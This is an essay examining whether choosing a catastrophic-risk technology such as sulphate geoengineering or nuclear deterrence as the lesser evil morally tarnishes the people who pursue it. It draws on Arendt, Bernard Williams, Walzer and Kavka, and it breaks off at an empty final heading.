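# Does pursuing a catastrophic-risk technology as the lesser evil corrupt the people who pursue it?

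## What the question asks

Some people defend technologies that could cause a catastrophe even though they dislike them. They argue that the work is bad but that leaving it undone would be worse. Examples include nuclear deterrence and solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In an article published in August 2006, Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate known for his work on the ozone layer, reluctantly supported exploring one form of geoengineering, the injection of sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. He wrote that cutting greenhouse gas emissions was "by far the preferred way" to deal with climate change. But he judged the efforts so far "grossly unsuccessful" and called the hope that the world would now act decisively "a pious wish". Figures in the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010)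 help to explain his pessimism. Global carbon emissions rose by almost thirty per cent between 1990 and 2005, from about 6.2 to 8.0 billion tonnes a year.

Suppose a younger atmospheric chemist reads Crutzen and agrees with him. She thinks sulphate injection is a bad thing to do to the planet but that unchecked warming would be worse, so she joins a research programme. Suppose also that her reasoning is sound. According to the tarnishing objection, choosing a lesser evil morally damages a person even if the choice is justified. Whether that is true of the chemist depends a good deal on what her critics mean by moral damage.

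### How solar geoengineering works

Aircraft, or guns mounted on ships, would carry sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There it would form a haze of fine particles that would cool the surface by reflecting a small part of the sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect, so scientists have a fair idea of the cooling to expect. But an eruption cools the Earth for only a year or two, while by Gardiner's figures a typical molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for several hundred years, and about 7 per cent of the gas stays for a hundred thousand. The injections would therefore have to continue for decades and possibly for centuries. Enthusiasts reply that delivering the sulphur would cost orders of magnitude less than moving economies to other sources of energy, and that in theory one country could do it alone.

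The haze does not remove carbon dioxide, which continues to acidify seawater and harm marine life. Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, lists other hazards, including damage to the ozone layer, shifts in rainfall that could bring drought to some regions, and the danger of stopping. If a war or a change of government ended the injections, the particles would soon disperse, the accumulated carbon dioxide would remain, and the warming that the haze had masked would arrive quickly. In the plans Gardiner considered, the masked warming was between 2 and 6 °C, about the size of the catastrophe that the injections were supposed to prevent. Because the speed of warming causes additional harm, a sudden stop would probably be worse than never having started. Gardiner reported in 2010 that many scientists had concluded that a programme, once it had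 run for a while, would in effect have to continue indefinitely.

### The form of the argument

In a lesser-evil argument, someone defends a bad option on the ground that every other available option is worse. Svoboda sets the argument out for geoengineering in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. In a climate emergency, all the available responses are likely to be bad.
2. Anyone forced to choose among bad options ought to choose the best of them.
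3. In a climate emergency, solar geoengineering is likely to be the best of them.
4. So in a climate emergency, people probably ought to deploy it.

Steps 1 and 3 depend partly on facts about droughts, ice sheets and the alternatives. Step 2 is the general moral principle, which could equally be used in an argument for keeping nuclear weapons. The conclusion is about what to do and leaves open how doing it affects the character of the person who does it, so a critic can accept all four steps and still raise the tarnishing objection.

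Crutzen's own argument was a little different, because nobody in 2006 was in the emergency. Gardiner puts the moment of choice about forty years or more into the future. Crutzen wanted research now so that people would have the option then. His argument therefore also assumes that the emergency may well come, because emissions cuts are failing, and that the technology will not be ready without early research. It also allows questions that a real emergency rules out. In Gardiner's comparison, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond should not stop to ask how he got there, but someone planning for such accidents certainly should ask, and might do better to build a wall around the pond.

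The chemist is preparing for an evil that she may never choose. She doesn't inject anything herself, and if cheap clean energy arrives first, nobody will. So an objection that applies to the official who gives the order in 2060 may not apply to her at all. But it could also apply to her more strongly, since a career spent working on an evil may change a person's attitudes more than signing a single order does.

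### Three readings of the objection

People who say that such a choice tarnishes the chooser can mean at least three things, and they do not always distinguish between them. Gardiner, for instance, writes both about choices that mar a life and about what the decision to geoengineer "might show about us".

On the verdict reading, the choice counts against the chemist's life, whatever she feels about it. This is a moral judgement, so only moral argument can support or undermine it, and a questionnaire about her feelings would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) distinguishes judgements that an act is right or wrong from judgements of a person's character and from judgements of blame. The verdict is an odd judgement because someone can hold it while granting that the act was right and blaming nobody for it. An opponent will appeal to the entry's Control Principle,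 that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. An official who takes office in the year of the emergency, for example, had no say in whether there would be one.

Ordinary judgement often ignores that principle, which gives the verdict reading some support. In Thomas Nagel's example, we condemn Germans who collaborated with the Nazis, even though some of them might have led exemplary lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929. But the collaborators acted wrongly, whereas the official is assumed to act rightly. The example therefore shows that bad luck in one's circumstances can expose one to judgement, but not that a justified act can earn a negative judgement.

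On the sign reading, the choice shows a fault, such as recklessness, that was already there. The evidence is the chemist's motives: whether she looked into other ways of helping before she joined, whether she would leave if emissions began to fall fast, and whether she wants to know which regions would lose their rain. Her decision to join is weak evidence by itself, because people with opposite motives can make the same decision.

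On the change reading, taking part alters her moral attitudes for the worse. Testing that causal claim requires knowing what she thought about imposing risks on strangers when she joined and what she thinks ten years later, along with the same answers from similar scientists who stayed out. Without the comparison group, a drift in the whole profession would look like an effect of the work. The earlier measurement is needed because, if a survey found only that geoengineering researchers were unusually relaxed about drought, the result would fit the sign reading equally well, since relaxed people may be the ones who apply. A change also shouldn't count as corruption if it comes from learning something, as when a researcher fears sulphate less because the tests went well.

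Each reading can be true while the others are false, as three versions of the chemist's career show. In one, she joins for exactly the reasons she gives, and after twenty years she still cares as much about the people at risk. The programme rightly goes ahead, and drought ruins farmers who would otherwise have escaped harm. There is no fault to reveal and no change to measure, yet the verdict reading may still be true of her.

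Suppose instead that she joined because the thought of controlling the climate thrilled her, that she cared little about harm to strangers both before and after joining, and that nobody ever deploys the technology. Only the sign reading holds here, because her choice shows what she was like but did not make her that way. A colleague who made the same choice from better motives is not to blame.

In another version of the case, she has good motives and the technology is never used, but the work gradually changes her. After two decades of handling the drought regions as a column in a table, she no longer thinks about the people who live there. Joining was innocent and revealed nothing wrong with her, but the change reading is still true. A critic may well think badly of the person she has become, but would be criticizing her indifference, which was not part of her decision to join.

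### Dilemmas and regret

A genuine moral dilemma is a situation in which every available act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the conditions: a person ought to do A and ought to do B, can do either, cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The last condition excludes many hard choices. In Plato's example, a man who has borrowed a weapon does no wrong by keeping it from a friend who has gone out of his mind, because the duty to prevent harm overrides the duty to repay. A standard candidate for a genuine dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother pick which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Many philosophers deny that even this is a genuine dilemma. One of their arguments uses two principles: a person who ought to do A and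 ought to do B ought to do both, and a person can do whatever she ought to do. Together these imply that she can do both, but in a dilemma she cannot. So either one of the principles is false, or Sophie never had both obligations and had only to save one child or the other. Owing something afterwards would not prove that she faced a dilemma, since, as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) observes, a person can owe an explanation, an apology or some compensation for an act that was not wrong. If the choice about geoengineering were a genuine dilemma, deployment would be wrong even as the best option, and step 2 of the lesser-evil argument would give no help.

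Agent-regret is Bernard Williams's term for the regret a person feels about what he himself did or took part in, even if he is not to blame. His example is a lorry driver who, though driving carefully, kills a child who runs into the road. The driver regrets that he killed the child, and we would have some doubts about him if he regretted the death only as a bystander would. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, distinguishes this feeling from guilt, which involves fault. Wojtowicz also separates accidents like the driver's from cases in which a person knows beforehand that whatever he does will be lamentable, as in lesser-evil choices. For such choices Scarre (2017), in *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*, suggests a feeling stronger than the driver's regret. He calls it compunction, a pricking of conscience at having had to act against one's own values. A person can have these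 feelings without wishing he had chosen differently. He may wish only that he had never faced the choice, and Svoboda builds his reply to Gardiner on that possibility. Agent-regret also complicates the change reading, because an official who sleeps badly after ordering the injections has changed, but probably not for the worse.

### Who the pursuers are

The chemist and the official are individuals with motives and attitudes, so all three readings can apply to them. They need not have caused the emergency. Svoboda describes a small island state that deploys the technology to keep the sea from taking its territory. The state's own emissions are very low, so any fault behind the crisis lies mostly with others.

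A state is a harder case than a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a collective can have obligations only if it has, or should have, a central standpoint from which to make decisions. A government meets that test, so it makes sense to ask whether a state has acted wrongly or recklessly. It is more doubtful that a state can feel regret, though its citizens can feel something close to regret for what it has done. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* reports David Enoch's view that people often feel this when their country commits a moral outrage.

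Gardiner extends the worry to whole generations, and even raises the possibility that geoengineering would tarnish humanity as such. This is hard to defend as a judgment about a single agent, because a generation has no government and most of its members have no say in decisions about the stratosphere. It is easier to defend as a claim about many separate people and the institutions they support. Researchers could then test the change reading by asking the same members of the public about cutting emissions before and after they learn that geoengineering is an option.

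## The moral cost to the person who does the lesser evil, 1964–1981

### Arendt on forgetting that it was evil

After the Second World War, many German officials who had kept their posts under Hitler argued that staying was the lesser evil because they had done it to prevent something worse. They said that colleagues who withdrew had shirked their responsibilities and thought only of their own souls. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial for his part in the murder of the Jews, answered them in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). She was less interested in convinced Nazis than in the civil servants whose expert knowledge kept the state running. She wrote that the political weakness of their argument had always been that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose ...".

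This is an early and clear statement of the change reading, and Arendt explains how the change happened. The regime introduced its measures against the Jews very gradually. Officials accepted each one because they thought refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She adds that the regime deliberately encouraged this reasoning, using small evils to accustom officials and the public to evil as such. An official who reasons this way compares each new measure with the worse one he fears, and never with the conditions of a few years earlier. After many such comparisons, he can end up accepting what he would have refused if it had been proposed all at once.

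Exactly what the officials forgot is less clear. At their trials they could still describe what they had gone along with as evil, since their defence depended on it. They had probably stopped treating the evil as a reason to object, resign or ask whether the argument for the lesser evil still held. Arendt does not distinguish between forgetting that something is evil and no longer acting on that knowledge, but her charge is hard to believe without this distinction.

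Arendt's evidence is history and courtroom testimony, and it doesn't fully separate the change reading from the sign reading. The officials offered their argument after the defeat, when they needed a defence, and some may never have thought of their work as a lesser evil at the time. Arendt also recalls that most public figures came round to the regime almost overnight at the beginning because they were eager to be on the winning side. Small compromises cannot have worn these people down, because they had hardly made any yet. She thinks the few who refused to take part did so because they were already in the habit of asking whether they could live with themselves afterwards, and they were unwilling to live with themselves as murderers.

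Her case also differs from those the tarnishing objection is about, because the objection concerns choices that really are justified, and by the end nobody could call the crimes of the Third Reich a lesser evil. Her point still applies in one respect, since a person who was right to accept an evil may stop checking whether it is still the lesser one. The atmospheric chemist would be in this position if she kept preparing sulphate injections after emissions had begun to fall fast, simply because that was now her work.

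Arendt answers the complaint that the people who withdrew were irresponsible by arguing that nobody can take responsibility for the world without some power over it, and that real powerlessness is a valid excuse. Yet she also thinks that the regime could not have functioned if enough people had withdrawn their support. Both can be true, because an official who can achieve nothing by resigning alone may achieve a great deal if a thousand others resign too. But he cannot count on the others to resign, and the defendants in the postwar trials all used this to excuse themselves, saying that somebody else would have done what they did if they had refused.

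### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams constructs a case in which that excuse is true and the person who would act instead would be worse. J. J. C. Smart's half of the book defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and Williams's half attacks it.

George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His poor health limits the work he can do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist answers that he is not too keen on it himself, but that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the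 post will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this man's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

George is in a more awkward position than the atmospheric chemist, who thinks the world may need what she is working on. He thinks nobody should be doing the research he would join, and apart from the salary, the only reason for him to join is that he would do it with less enthusiasm than the person who would otherwise take the job.

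In Williams's second case, Jim, on a botanical expedition, arrives by accident in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty inhabitants as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. The other nineteen will go free if he accepts, but a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty if he refuses. The captives are begging him to accept.

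A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would regard both answers as obvious. Williams thinks the first answer is wrong and the second is probably right but far from obvious. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Utilitarians have to accept this doctrine because they care only about outcomes, regardless of who brings them about. To them, if George refuses the job, he is responsible for whatever his rival achieves that George would not have.

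Williams objects to this by appealing to integrity, by which he means the connection between what a person does and the convictions they have built their life around. He starts from a point he thinks utilitarians should grant, that people find happiness by caring about things other than happiness, such as a person, a career or a cause. He calls the deepest of these concerns commitments, and one of his examples is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare.

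If George decides as a utilitarian, he has to count his commitment as just one satisfaction among those of everyone the decision affects. He then has to accept the job because his rival is zealous, though he might have had to refuse it if the rival were lazy. Another man's ambitions therefore determine whether George will spend his working life on the thing he most opposes. Williams thinks it absurd to demand this of him, because it would make George a channel between other people's projects and the best available outcome, and his actions would no longer come from his own convictions. Williams says the demand is, in that quite literal sense, an attack on George's integrity.

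Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian should give no weight to George's unhappiness in the laboratory, and his own objection does not rest on it. If taking the job is right, George's bad feelings about it are irrational by utilitarian standards. Utilitarians should not count irrational feelings, because then the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority could justify removing the minority.

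The change reading therefore misses Williams's point, since he thinks George is damaged by deferring to the utilitarian calculation, however the laboratory affects him later. George's case doesn't support the verdict reading either, because Williams thinks taking the job would be wrong, and the tarnishing objection is about right choices. Jim's case would be a better test, because he probably ought to shoot, but Williams says little about how we should judge him afterwards.

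### The unthinkable

Earlier in the same essay, Williams describes a man who would not even weigh such an offer. Some courses of action are so unthinkable to him that they don't occur to him as options, and he would find it dishonourable or absurd to treat them as options. He also finds some situations so monstrous that he doubts moral reasoning could give any answer in them, and he thinks it insane, or at best frivolous, to spend time working out what he would do there. A utilitarian, by contrast, will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one, Williams remarks. He denies that reason simply requires people to obey the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's call to think the unthinkable.

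Williams also suggests how people might lose this attitude. Once they no longer regard certain acts as completely ruled out, they become willing to ask which extreme circumstances would justify those acts, which requires comparing one extreme with another. With practice, milder cases begin to seem different only in degree, and it seems irrational not to reason about them in the same way. An official who has worked out when he would sacrifice a city may see no reason not to make the same calculation about a village.

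Arendt's officials had to accept actual measures before they grew used to them, whereas in Williams's account the change begins with thinking. If Williams is right, even paper studies of an emergency technology could morally harm the people who do them. Gardiner later used the idea of the unthinkable to argue against geoengineering. But Williams says only that this change might happen, and gives no example. Psychologists have since run experiments on people who merely contemplate forbidden trade-offs.

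He also does not recommend that everybody stop thinking about extreme cases. He says that it might be sensible to believe that any type of action could be wrong if its consequences were bad enough. Anyone who believes this has to think about when consequences would be that bad, if only to recognise such a case when it comes. Somebody still has to plan for disasters, but the danger he describes gives planners a reason to reason carefully, and perhaps to wonder why these calculations have become easier for them.

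### Walzer's guilty politician

In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) wrote about the kind of person Williams had left aside, who does something terrible and is right to do it. He called this the problem of dirty hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he adapted the phrase from the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

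In Walzer's best-known example, a politician comes to power during a long colonial war by promising peace and decolonization. He has always opposed the war and has said often and angrily that torture is wrong. When he arrives in the colonial capital to negotiate, a terrorist campaign is under way. Bombs hidden in apartment buildings around the city will go off within twenty-four hours, and his side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where they are. His officials ask him to authorise torture, and he gives the order for the sake of the people who would otherwise die. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, trace the example to Walzer's concern with the choices politicians and generals faced in the Algerian War of 1954 to 1962.

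Walzer judges that the politician did what he should have done and is also guilty of a moral crime. Nick and de Wijze report that the most persistent criticism of this view is that it is incoherent, because an act cannot be both obligatory and wrong. Walzer replies by describing how people defend themselves. Someone who justifies an act denies fault, while someone who offers an excuse usually admits it. People who break a moral rule for a good reason tend to justify and excuse themselves at once, as Hamlet does when he says that he must be cruel only to be kind. Walzer concludes that the rule still stands after they have overridden it.

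That may show that the order leaves something morally unresolved, but an opponent can accept this without calling the politician guilty. The politician might owe the tortured man an explanation and compensation even if the order was not wrong. Walzer needs a further reason to call him guilty, and he looks for one by comparing two members of a firing squad.

Some firing squads load a few of the rifles with blanks, so that each man can hope he did not kill anyone. If the execution is just, Walzer sees no harm in the trick, which spares innocent men a painful feeling. But a man might believe that the prisoner is innocent and join the squad anyway for some overriding reason. If the blanks comforted him, we would doubt that he seriously believed it. Guilt like his depends on what he believes he has done, so the blanks should not remove it. The comparison explains well why a sincere person in the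 politician's place would think himself guilty. It does not show that he would be right, and for that Walzer relies mostly on the fact that many of us would agree.

Walzer's reasons for wanting such a person in office are easier to accept. Scruples are evidence that a leader is good, and they keep him from overriding moral rules too quickly or too often. Walzer expects someone who has ordered torture to feel more than the sadness of St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who found killing terrible but did not think it wrong in a just war.

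Some utilitarians also want leaders to feel guilty, because guilt restrains them. Walzer answers that a leader who accepts this account, and so believes that he has done nothing wrong and that his guilt is merely useful, will probably stop feeling it. Guilt of Walzer's kind would also help to prevent the forgetting that Arendt describes, because a leader who still believes that he committed a crime has not forgotten that what he chose was evil. If Walzer is right, a critic looking for signs of corruption should worry more about a politician who feels no guilt after giving the order than about one who does.

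But Walzer does not trust private guilt by itself. He compares three ideas of the politician with dirty hands. Machiavelli's prince does bad things well and receives glory, and we never learn what he thinks of himself. The sociologist Max Weber imagined a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul for politics and suffers for it ever after. Walzer objects that this hero decides for himself how much he should suffer. Nobody else can check his suffering, so we may suspect him of hypocrisy or of enjoying it. His crimes are limited only by how much he can suffer, and Walzer thinks the limit should be how much the rest of us can.

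The third idea comes from *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian terrorists who kill for their cause and accept execution as the penalty. Walzer finds the play extreme but prefers its doctrine. On this view, a politician who has committed a definite crime should receive a definite penalty, though we would also honour him for the good he had done. Once he has been punished, his hands are clean again, or as clean as hands can be. A public penalty would confirm that the act was wrong and make people consider how serious the crime was, which matters because politicians often commit crimes that they only think are necessary.

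Walzer admits that nobody is in a position to impose the penalty. Someone who breaks moral rules for reasons of state usually acts as an official, and no authority other than a priest punishes him, whereas a person who breaks the law for moral reasons faces the state's courts. Severity is also a problem, because a penalty heavy enough to deter would deter some leaders from acts that Walzer thinks they ought to perform. A light or symbolic penalty would avoid this but do less to keep the moral stakes high. Nick and de Wijze likewise note that the standard justifications of punishment fit such cases poorly.

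Two features of Walzer's view limit what critics of catastrophic-risk technologies can take from it. First, he judges a particular act, which the agent can fully atone for. A lasting judgement on the agent's whole life would need another argument. Second, he writes mainly about politicians, who act in other people's name and have chosen to seek office. He thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might be forced to do terrible things. George holds no elected office, so on this view he is free to stay out of the laboratory.

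In his later work on war, Walzer also set a much higher threshold. Nick and de Wijze explain that he came to accept deliberately killing innocent people in a just war only when an enemy threatened the survival of the whole community. If a similar standard applied to technologies that could kill on that scale, a modest expected net benefit would not justify them.

### The charge of self-indulgence

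When someone refuses to do a lesser evil, other people may suffer for it. If Jim walks away, nineteen people die whom he could have saved, and their relatives can truthfully tell him so. If the politician refuses to order torture, the bombs may go off. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a person who says that others will no doubt bring about evil, but that at least it won't come about through him, as having "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue". The German officials had made a cruder version of the same complaint about colleagues who withdrew. The objection is powerful against anyone who gives moral stain as a reason for refusing, because the refuser seems to put the condition of his own soul ahead of other people's lives.

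Williams had answered one form of this objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. A critic who calls Jim squeamish is telling him to treat his horror as just an unpleasant sensation, which would count for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim also experiences the horror as a sense that shooting a captive is wrong. He may be mistaken, and he should ask himself whether he is, but being called squeamish is no reason to think so.

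Williams gave a fuller reply in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay collected in his book *Moral Luck* (1981). He assumes that the choice is reliable, meaning that if the agent refuses, it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that the worse outcome, or something worse still, will follow. He calls it a cop-out when some opponents of utilitarianism defend refusal by saying that we can never rely on people who make threats to keep their word, so giving in may achieve nothing.

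Williams replies that self-indulgence depends on motive, and that refusing does not by itself reveal the motive. A generous man thinks about the person who needs help, while a self-indulgent man thinks about his own generosity instead and takes pleasure in having expressed his fine character. Any moral motive can become self-indulgent in this way, including the utilitarian one. Williams imagines a man who follows the utilitarian's advice and abandons someone dependent on him for the sake of the general welfare. The man is still self-indulgent, because he seems to care less about anybody's welfare than about his picture of himself as a virtuous utilitarian.

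Williams says that a person shows integrity when he acts from the motives that are most deeply his own. Integrity is not itself one of those motives, so a person who acts with integrity is thinking about whatever he cares for, and not, self-indulgently, about preserving his integrity. Williams says much the same about the words "not through me", which express a refusal but not the reason for it. The person who refuses may be afraid of pollution, which in these circumstances can look like cowardice. He may be too proud to let somebody else's threats dictate what he does, though Williams thinks that pride alone would be a poor reason when innocent people are at risk. Or he may have a serious objection to the act.

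Williams does not offer this as an answer to the problem of dirty hands. He notes that politicians have a relationship of trust with people who expect results from them, and that moral expectations are weaker in politics, especially in international affairs. How much a person's private conscience should count at all is also partly in dispute in politics, a complication that George's choice does not have.

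### Does the answer protect George?

By Williams's test, George's refusal is self-indulgent if he is thinking of himself as a man who never worked on such weapons, but not if he is thinking of the people they would kill. He seems to have the better motive. He badly needs the job, and Williams treats a sacrifice by the agent himself as some evidence of sincerity, because it leaves less room for self-regard. But his wife and children would also go on living with the strain, for the sake of a scruple that his wife does not share.

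George's objection raises a harder problem. If he wants fewer of these weapons in the world, he could probably do more for that aim by taking the job and working slowly. To refuse, he needs a separate objection to making them himself, which sounds very like "not through me". Williams would look for the motive behind the words, and a likely one is plain aversion to spending his days on new ways of poisoning people. That aversion is not a thought about his own virtue, just as a man who cannot bring himself to hit a child is not thinking about his reputation for gentleness.

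In discussing Jim, Williams asks how far an objection to killing people is simply an application of an objection to their being killed. We can similarly ask whether George objects to making weapons only because he objects to their being made. If so, he has no ground for refusing once he is sure that refusing will speed up the work.

Even if George's motives are good, he may have made the wrong decision. Suppose that the rival takes the job, the laboratory finishes a weapon two years sooner, and a government uses it in those two years. Without accusing George of vanity, the victims' families can say that he could have delayed the weapon and did not. The reply about self-indulgence does not answer this objection. George would need Williams's earlier argument about integrity, which Williams himself does not treat as settling Jim's case.

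How well George is protected therefore depends on how bad the result of his refusal would be and how certain it is. In the story, the result is only that one laboratory's work is done with more zeal. If his refusal were certain to lead to the destruction of a city, he would be in much the same position as Jim. Defenders of a catastrophic-risk technology often claim that more is at stake than in Jim's case, but they can rarely be as sure as Jim is of what will happen if they refuse. Williams accepts that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be.

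Arendt's worry gives George another reason to refuse, one that a utilitarian should take seriously. Apart from the help to his family, the benefit of hiring George is that he is less keen than his rival. If ten years in the laboratory make him keen, that benefit disappears. Williams generally distrusted appeals to effects on the agent's character, because philosophers tend to bring in improbable ones when they want to reach a respectable answer. But in George's case the effect bears directly on the decision, because the older chemist's plan works only while George stays reluctant. Walzer would want guilt to sustain that reluctance and a public penalty to reinforce it, but nobody at the laboratory will penalise George for doing his job well. The older chemist also says that he is not keen on the work, yet he is recruiting for it, and Williams does not say how he became involved.

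## Nuclear deterrence and deliberate self-corruption, 1978–1990

A government that threatens to answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities with nuclear weapons hopes never to do so, but the threat may fail unless the people in charge really would carry it out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) concluded that if they know carrying it out would be wrong, it could be right for a good person in that position to try to become morally worse.

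### The special deterrent situation

Kavka imagines a superpower, N, whose rival might attack it with nuclear weapons or use them for blackmail. N's leaders believe that only the threat of retaliation will hold the rival back, and that leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But they also see that retaliating would be wrong once a surprise attack had destroyed their country. It would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people and might release enough fallout to end the human race. Even a British government pamphlet that Anthony Kenny quotes in *The Logic of Deterrence* opened its case for the country's own nuclear weapons with the statement that nobody could win a nuclear war.

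Kavka calls N's predicament a special deterrent situation. A person is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people.
2. That intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the offence or less.
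4. If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka replaced the comparison of harms in condition 3 with a requirement that a utilitarian calculation, including probabilities, substantially favour having the intention. He expected few real cases to meet all four conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative. But strategists often said that only a real intention to retaliate would deter a nuclear attack, so he left open the possibility that the superpowers were in such a situation.

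### An example with invented numbers

Suppose N's leaders are choosing a policy for the next twenty years. All the figures are invented. An attack would kill 100 million of N's people, and retaliation would kill 80 million of the rival's. The chance of an attack is 20 per cent if N does not sincerely intend to retaliate and 1 per cent if it does. If N sincerely intends to retaliate and is attacked, it retaliates.

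| | No sincere intention | Sincere intention |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack | 20% | 1% |
| Deaths if the attack comes | 100 million | 180 million |
| Deaths if it does not come | 0 | 0 |
| Expected deaths (chance × deaths) | 20 million | 1.8 million |

Sincerely intending to retaliate reduces expected deaths by 18.2 million. But if the attack comes, the leaders can either hold fire, leaving 100 million dead, or retaliate, raising the toll to 180 million without saving anyone. They ought to hold fire, and a leader who would hold fire does not have the intention that lowered the risk of attack to 1 per cent.

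The result depends heavily on the assumption that only sincerity works. If a bluff kept the chance of attack below 1.8 per cent, N would expect fewer deaths by bluffing. The sincere policy also endangers people who did nothing to create the problem, since expected deaths among the rival's population rise from zero to 800,000.

### From the intention to the corruption

To get from these figures to a duty, Kavka assumes that when an enormous amount is at stake, a person should do whatever has the best expected results, even if other moral considerations count against it. He limits this premise so that non-utilitarians can accept it. It applies only when the act would prevent harm, people would probably suffer serious injustice if the agent held back, and the agent runs no more than a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. In the example, that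 risk is 1 per cent.

Forming an intention is something a person can do, so the assumption applies to it too. N's leaders ought to form the intention to retaliate, although it would be wrong to act on it. This conclusion, Kavka's first paradox, contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle is very plausible. A man who sets out to commit murder is still blameworthy if his victim dies of a heart attack first, and so is a man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult but is never insulted again. Kavka replies that we usually judge an intention by the act it leads to because an intention usually has no other important effects. A deterrent intention also affects the rival, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. A leader can want to have the intention because it prevents an attack, without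 wanting to retaliate.

According to the second paradox, a good and rational leader cannot form the intention to retaliate. He would have to either reject the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating, which would mean he isn't good, or accept them and be disposed to retaliate anyway, which would mean he isn't rational. He can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka thinks this would only be trying to form the intention. A vengeful leader who wants to punish attackers at any cost to others has no such difficulty. So a bad person can do the right thing here when a good person can't, although we ordinarily assume that the right act is the one a good person would do.

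If the good leader still wants to protect his country, he has to change himself. He could begin a process, such as a programme of re-education, that he expects will make him care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Strategists had already discussed giving control of retaliation to people known to be eager for it, or to an automatic machine. Kavka adds that a leader could give it to his own future self. His third paradox is that it can be morally right for a good and rational person to try to corrupt himself.

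Such an attempt would probably fail, but Kavka points out that the leader can bluff while he tries and keep bluffing if he fails. In the invented example, even an attempt with a one-in-four chance of working would cut expected deaths from 20 million to about 15.5 million. The same reasoning implies that it would be wrong for a leader who is already vengeful to reform.

In a footnote, Kavka credits Donald Regan with a shorter argument for the third paradox. A villain credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself. Nobody has to intend retaliation, yet the premise about enormous stakes still implies that the man should do as the villain says. The conclusion therefore depends on that moral premise, and deterrence provides circumstances in which the premise might actually apply. A critic can reject the premise or deny that the circumstances ever arise.

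A supporter should also count the other harm a corrupted leader might do. Kavka acknowledges that forming the intention may bring risks of other evil acts, and limits his argument to cases where the combined risk is small. In the example, if the newly vengeful leaders had a 10 per cent chance of starting an equally deadly war themselves, nearly all the benefit would disappear.

### Corruption as the means

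Kavka's case ties the damage to the lesser evil more closely than any other version of the change reading. Arendt's officials lost their sense of evil as a by-product of staying at their posts. The atmospheric chemist who stopped thinking about the people in the drought regions could have done her work equally well if she had kept thinking about them. But a leader in Kavka's case who remains good has failed to do what was needed. Measures that might protect the chemist, such as shorter postings or regular visits to the places at risk, would defeat the purpose if they worked on him. If he was good and rational at the start and now has the intention, he must have changed for the worse, so no survey is needed to establish it.

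Kavka considers an objection from Thomas Nagel, who thought it incoherent to speak of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity, because making a justified sacrifice preserves one's integrity. Kavka answers that this would be true if people could lose virtue only by acting wrongly, but a person can also start a process that leaves him less virtuous later, and he may be right to start it.

This supports the change reading but not a negative verdict on the leader's life. Kavka expects us to disapprove of the leader's new traits while admiring the person he was, who gave up part of his virtue for others. But he adds that if the leader succeeded in corrupting himself, we might wonder whether he had been entirely virtuous beforehand, so even here the sign reading is hard to exclude. Kavka suspects we would most admire someone who sincerely tried to corrupt himself and failed.

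David Gauthier offered a way to avoid the corruption. He argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. If the same were true of morality, a good leader could intend to retaliate and stay good. Kavka replied with a puzzle in which someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very sick for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you have been paid, you have no reason to drink. The example seems to refute any general rule that a good reason to intend something is also a good reason to do it.

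### Does deterrence need a wicked intention?

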